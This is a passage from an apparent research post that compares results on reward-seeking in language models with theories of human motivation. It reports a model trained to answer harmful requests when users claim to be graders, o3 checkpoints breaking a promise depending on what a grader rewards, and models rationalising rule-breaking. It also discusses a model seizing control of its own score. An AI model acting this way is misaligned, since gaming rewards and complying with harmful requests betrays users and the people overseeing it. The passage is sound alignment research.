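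In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when the user claimed to be one of its graders and to give low scores for cautious answers. By the end of training, the model answered 96% of harmful requests when the user made this claim and under 1% otherwise. In its reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers, the model treated the grader's wishes as a reason to comply.

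Training can therefore produce a model that cites its grader's wishes as a reason for breaking rules. But this result comes from a single run that rewarded exactly that response, so it does not show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

### What accounts of human motivation would have predicted

Someone who thinks people pursue reward itself, and get better at it as their planning improves, would have expected o3's behaviour to depend more on the grader as training went on. Seth Herd made roughly this prediction about capable planners in 2024, and the o3 results fit it. His view also implies that such a model should take control of its score if it safely can. The promise test gave the model no opportunity to do this, and the 2024 tampering experiment is too old to be much evidence about current models.

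In Turner's account, reward leaves people attached to things like pizza and friends. This would have suggested a model with various narrower motives. A model that had come to like finishing programs, for example, should break its promise about as often no matter what the grader rewards. The early o3 checkpoint came fairly close to this, but the late one did not.

Turner can reply that language models, unlike children, know about reward before it starts to shape them. This is a good reply, but it weakens his use of people as evidence. If knowing about reward early makes such a difference, the fact that most people don't pursue dopamine is a poor guide to what a language model will do.

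Byrnes's theory fits the promise test better than either view, because it predicts that an agent without Approval Reward will have no reason to follow rules when it gains nothing by following them. But Byrnes doubts that language models are such agents.

Deutsch would not have expected any of these models to choose its own aims. A system that keeps or breaks a promise according to what a grader rewards is close to what he means by an obedient program. He would expect a person in that position to be able to decide that the grader was wrong. The late checkpoint kept its promise in 13% of trials when it believed that the grader would reward breaking it, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it had a reason or made a mistake.

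The character-trained models are harder for all these accounts to explain. A model that cared only about reward would not need to persuade itself that a knife is a small weapon. People who make such excuses usually still accept the rule they are breaking, and the models may have kept some commitment to their own rules. But the models had also learned from examples to mention their rules while reasoning, so the excuses may be only a habit left over from that training.
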